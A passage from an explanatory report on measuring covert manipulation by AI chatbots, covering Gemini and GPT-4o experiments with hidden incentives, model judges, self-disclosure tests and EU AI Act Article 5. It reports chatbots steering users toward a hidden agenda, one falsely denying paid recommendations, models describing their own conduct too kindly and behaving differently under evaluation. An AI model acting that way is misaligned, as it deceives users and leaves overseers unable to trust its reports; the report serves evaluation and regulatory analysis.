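That is a good reason not to treat a count of cues as a measure of influence. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations and not in the health ones, where the manipulative instructions raised switching from 41% to 55%. Even in policy, the difference in switching has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the extra cues could have had a moderate effect. The associations with particular cues are also hard to interpret, since Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

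The evaluation did not directly measure whether participants noticed or endorsed the influence. As the closest measure, participants rated on a 5-point scale, before the debriefing, whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective and whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In finance, both versions scored 3.8 for putting the participant first, although both had instructions to favour one fund. In health, they scored only 2.7 and 3.0. The lower scores may reflect suspicion, but participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful. Without ratings of a neutral chatbot, it is impossible to tell how much of the criticism was a false alarm.

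Google DeepMind's experiments already end with a debriefing and a quiz to check that participants understood it, so it could add awareness probes, a second choice, and questions about the chatbot's methods and aim with little extra work. Estimating the told effect would take more work because it requires extra groups of participants.

### Predicting how far people will change their minds

If a language model could accurately estimate from a conversation how much it had changed someone's mind, developers would need fewer experiments. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using conversations between 1,035 people and a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Participants asked for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as pushing risky investments, and in others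 it had a hidden incentive meant to benefit people. Some versions of the chatbot also used participants' personal details.

Before and after the chat, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are high-risk. Their ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points.

Shen and colleagues first tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language. Almost all of the scores had close to zero correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception was a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. The presence of recognisable tactics in a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes someone's mind.

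The researchers then gave four language models each transcript, the statement and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o doing best. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

These predictions are better than chance but not accurate enough to replace an experiment. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change. The other three models were off by 15.6 to 16.6 points, about the same as predicting no change. Some of the correlation may also come from the starting ratings. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and a model can predict this without reading the conversation.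 Comparing these predictions with ones based only on the starting rating would show how much the transcript adds.

The accuracy also varied with the chatbot's incentive. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot used personal details to pursue a harmful incentive. All four models did worst when it used them to pursue a beneficial one. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies make belief change easier to predict. If they are right, such predictions will be least reliable when influence is subtle, which is the kind evaluators have the greatest need to detect.

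Even a perfect prediction of belief change would not show whether the person noticed the influence. Shen and colleagues also asked participants how manipulative the chatbot seemed and, after revealing its hidden incentive, whether that incentive was morally wrong. Asking models to predict those answers would test more directly whether the models can stand in for informed users.

### Simulated users and model judges

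Google DeepMind's researchers had Gemini talk to simulated users (language models playing the part of people) with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to its suggestions. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden objective, and 1.9% when it was just trying to help the user decide.

With simulated users, the two versions with hidden objectives ranked in the same order as with real people, but the rates were more than twice as high. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently. They also note that simulations allowed more adversarial instructions than they could ethically use on people. So simulated users are helpful for comparing versions of a model and for finding bad replies before anyone sees them, but they are a poor guide to how often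 such replies will occur.

Simulated users provide even weaker evidence of whether real users would notice the influence. A language model was trained on a lot of text about sales tactics, so it may detect the grinder chatbot's slant where a busy shopper would not. If the evaluator instructs it to act like someone who notices nothing, its answers will mostly reflect that instruction. A simulated shopper also has no money at stake and will never use the grinder.

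Model judges have a similar weakness with subtle cases. Google DeepMind's judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched the labels of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, and their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below 0.

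Akbulut and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the judge applied a more stable definition of manipulation. But 0.15 is very low, so a safer conclusion is that the experts, the raters and the judge did not share a standard for what counts as manipulation in borderline cases. A judge can also miss influence that isn't on its list of cues. For example, none of the eight cues covers the grinder chatbot's warm wording or its silence about the rival's merits.

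An evaluator can instead give a model judge everything an informed user would know, including the retailer's instructions and the measured effect on sales, and ask whether that user would approve. This way, the evaluator doesn't have to ask the judge to pretend ignorance. The evaluator still has to check the judge against real people, for example by collecting informed users' opinions of 40 influences and comparing them with the judge's predictions.

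If the judge ranks the 40 influences in much the same order as people do but predicts approval rates that are 15 points too high, the evaluator could correct for the error and use the judge to decide which new influences need a human study. If the judge does well on false claims but badly on omissions, the evaluator should not use it to screen a sales chatbot. The evaluator would have to repeat the check for other countries and subjects, because Google DeepMind's results varied so much between them.

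### Disclosure rules that a model applies to itself

Some developers include rules about influence in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This disclosure test is close to the publicity principle, but the model applies it to its own conduct during a conversation.

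The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against steering users to pursue the assistant's own agenda. Its examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints. The grinder chatbot does both, but the agenda is the retailer's, so the rule on its own does not clearly cover this case.

An evaluator could turn the disclosure rule into a test like this:

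1. Give the model a sales role with the retailer's instructions, and let it advise shoppers.
2. In a copy of each conversation, ask it to describe how it influenced the shopper and why, and whether it would be comfortable telling her.
3. Ask it to predict what share of shoppers would object.
4. Compare its description with the instructions and the transcript, and add anything it left out.
5. Show the corrected description to real shoppers and ask whether they object.

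The copy matters because the question might otherwise change how the model treats the shopper. Suppose the evaluator repeats this for 200 kinds of influence, with these invented results:

| | Most informed shoppers accept it | Most informed shoppers object |
|---|---|---|
| Model would disclose it | 120 | 30 |
| Model would not disclose it | 10 | 40 |

The model's judgement matches the shoppers' in 160 of the 200 cases (80%). But it would classify as acceptable 30 of the 70 influences (43%) that most shoppers object to, so it would pass a test based on its own judgement despite these errors.

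This could happen because the model misjudges people. It may treat leaving out a rival's merits as ordinary salesmanship and be willing to disclose it. It may also describe its conduct too kindly, for example by writing that it "highlighted a grinder suited to her needs", and be willing to disclose that description. Or it may be unable to report accurately what it did. If training rewarded the model for showing expensive products first, its account of its behaviour may not mention the order.

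A rule about being comfortable with disclosure also doesn't require the model to disclose anything. A shopper who never asks about a commission is still unaware of it, even if the chatbot would explain it when asked. The evaluator should therefore have testers ask directly whether anyone is paying for the recommendations, since at least one advertising chatbot in Tang and colleagues' study falsely denied it.

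A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) classes it as deception when a system changes its behaviour during an evaluation in a way that misrepresents how it normally operates. Repeating the test on real conversations after release, with users' permission, would help to detect such changes.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

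The first prohibition in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

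The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann notes for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain its interpretation of the ban but are not binding. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes an amendment that added two more prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026. The ban on manipulation remains in force.

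An evaluator can match each part of the ban to a measurement:

| What the law requires | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Instructions, training rewards and transcripts; what users noticed, compared with users of a neutral system |
| Material distortion of behaviour | The untold effect |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | What users understood; how their choices change when they learn the missing facts |
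| A decision they would not otherwise have taken | The minimum share of users whose choice the system must have changed |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Money lost, damage to health, distress, and how long these last |

None of these measurements settles the legal question by itself, because the Act sets no numerical thresholds for "materially", "appreciably" or "significant". A 30-point change in purchases is strong evidence that the grinder chatbot altered behaviour, but a court would have to decide whether the change was a material distortion.

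The kind of technique matters too. If "subliminal" covers only stimuli people cannot perceive, the grinder chatbot is not subliminal, because the shopper can read every word it writes. Franklin and colleagues prefer a broader definition by Bermúdez and others, which covers influence when a person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. An evaluator could test for each kind of unawareness with a separate question, and the shopper might well be unaware in all three ways.

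Deceptive techniques are easier to recognise. Freshfields, a law firm, says the guidelines cover false or misleading information that aims to deceive people and influence their behaviour, or has that effect. One example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines also associate "lawful persuasion" with transparency and free, informed consent. Tests of whether users noticed the influence and consented to it would therefore be useful evidence for a company that says it was only persuading people.

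Showing that users noticed a technique is not a complete defence, however. Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, also refers to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. A company that showed shoppers a notice about its commission would therefore still need to know whether the notice helped them resist.

Whether a user could make an informed decision is also partly a matter of definition. Writing about a 2023 draft of the Act, Franklin and colleagues proposed four requirements:

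- She fully understands the relevant information, the possible outcomes and her alternatives.
- The information is accurate and sufficient.
- Nobody has used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques on her.
- She understands how far the AI system may be influencing her choice.

The evaluator can test the first and last by questioning users, and the second by comparing the system's answers with the facts. The third is circular as a test of impairment. If a manipulative technique makes a decision uninformed by definition, proving the technique also proves the impairment, even though the law requires both. It would be better to leave the third out and ask whether users of the slanted chatbot understand their options less well than users of the neutral one.

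### Hidden influence that the ban may miss

The harm requirement excludes a lot of covert influence. Suppose the promoted grinder costs $60 more than the rival and is no better. The chatbot would cost 30 in every 100 shoppers $60 each, which is probably not significant harm. The total across a million shoppers would be $18 million, but it is unclear whether many small losses add up to significant harm to a group. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. EU consumer law may protect shoppers better, since it restricts undisclosed paid placement in search results.

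Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised an earlier draft for targeting hidden content when the real danger is hidden intent. Building on the hidden-influence account of manipulation, she gave the example of a tobacco company paying social media influencers to include cigarettes in their posts. Teenagers can see the cigarettes but may not realise that someone is trying to get them to smoke. She also objected that the draft covered only physical and psychological harm, and that it protected certain vulnerable groups but ignored weaknesses that an AI system discovers in an individual.

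The final text addresses part of this criticism. It covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and its recital includes harm to financial interests and harm that accumulates over time. But a breach still requires impaired decision-making and significant harm, so a hidden intention alone is not enough. Cohen expected it to be difficult to prove that an AI system caused the harm, and doing so will often require a randomised comparison that only the company can easily run.

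Franklin and colleagues object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences, which an AI system could change long before they act on them. If a companion chatbot spent a year making its user care more about status, and she then took out a ruinous loan for a car, there might be no single conversation to blame. An evaluator would have to track users' preferences for months to detect this.

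Pre-release experiments also can't test significant harm directly, because causing it would be unethical. Google DeepMind's participants risked only a few dollars in bonus pay, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or high-stakes topics. An evaluator has to estimate significant harm from experiments with small stakes and imaginary decisions, then check the estimate against complaints, refunds and other records after release.

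The Act also addresses manipulation outside Article 5. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that its rules for AI models address. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Evaluations like Google DeepMind's suit these rules better than Article 5, because they test what a model can do rather than what a particular product did to its users. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not manipulation.
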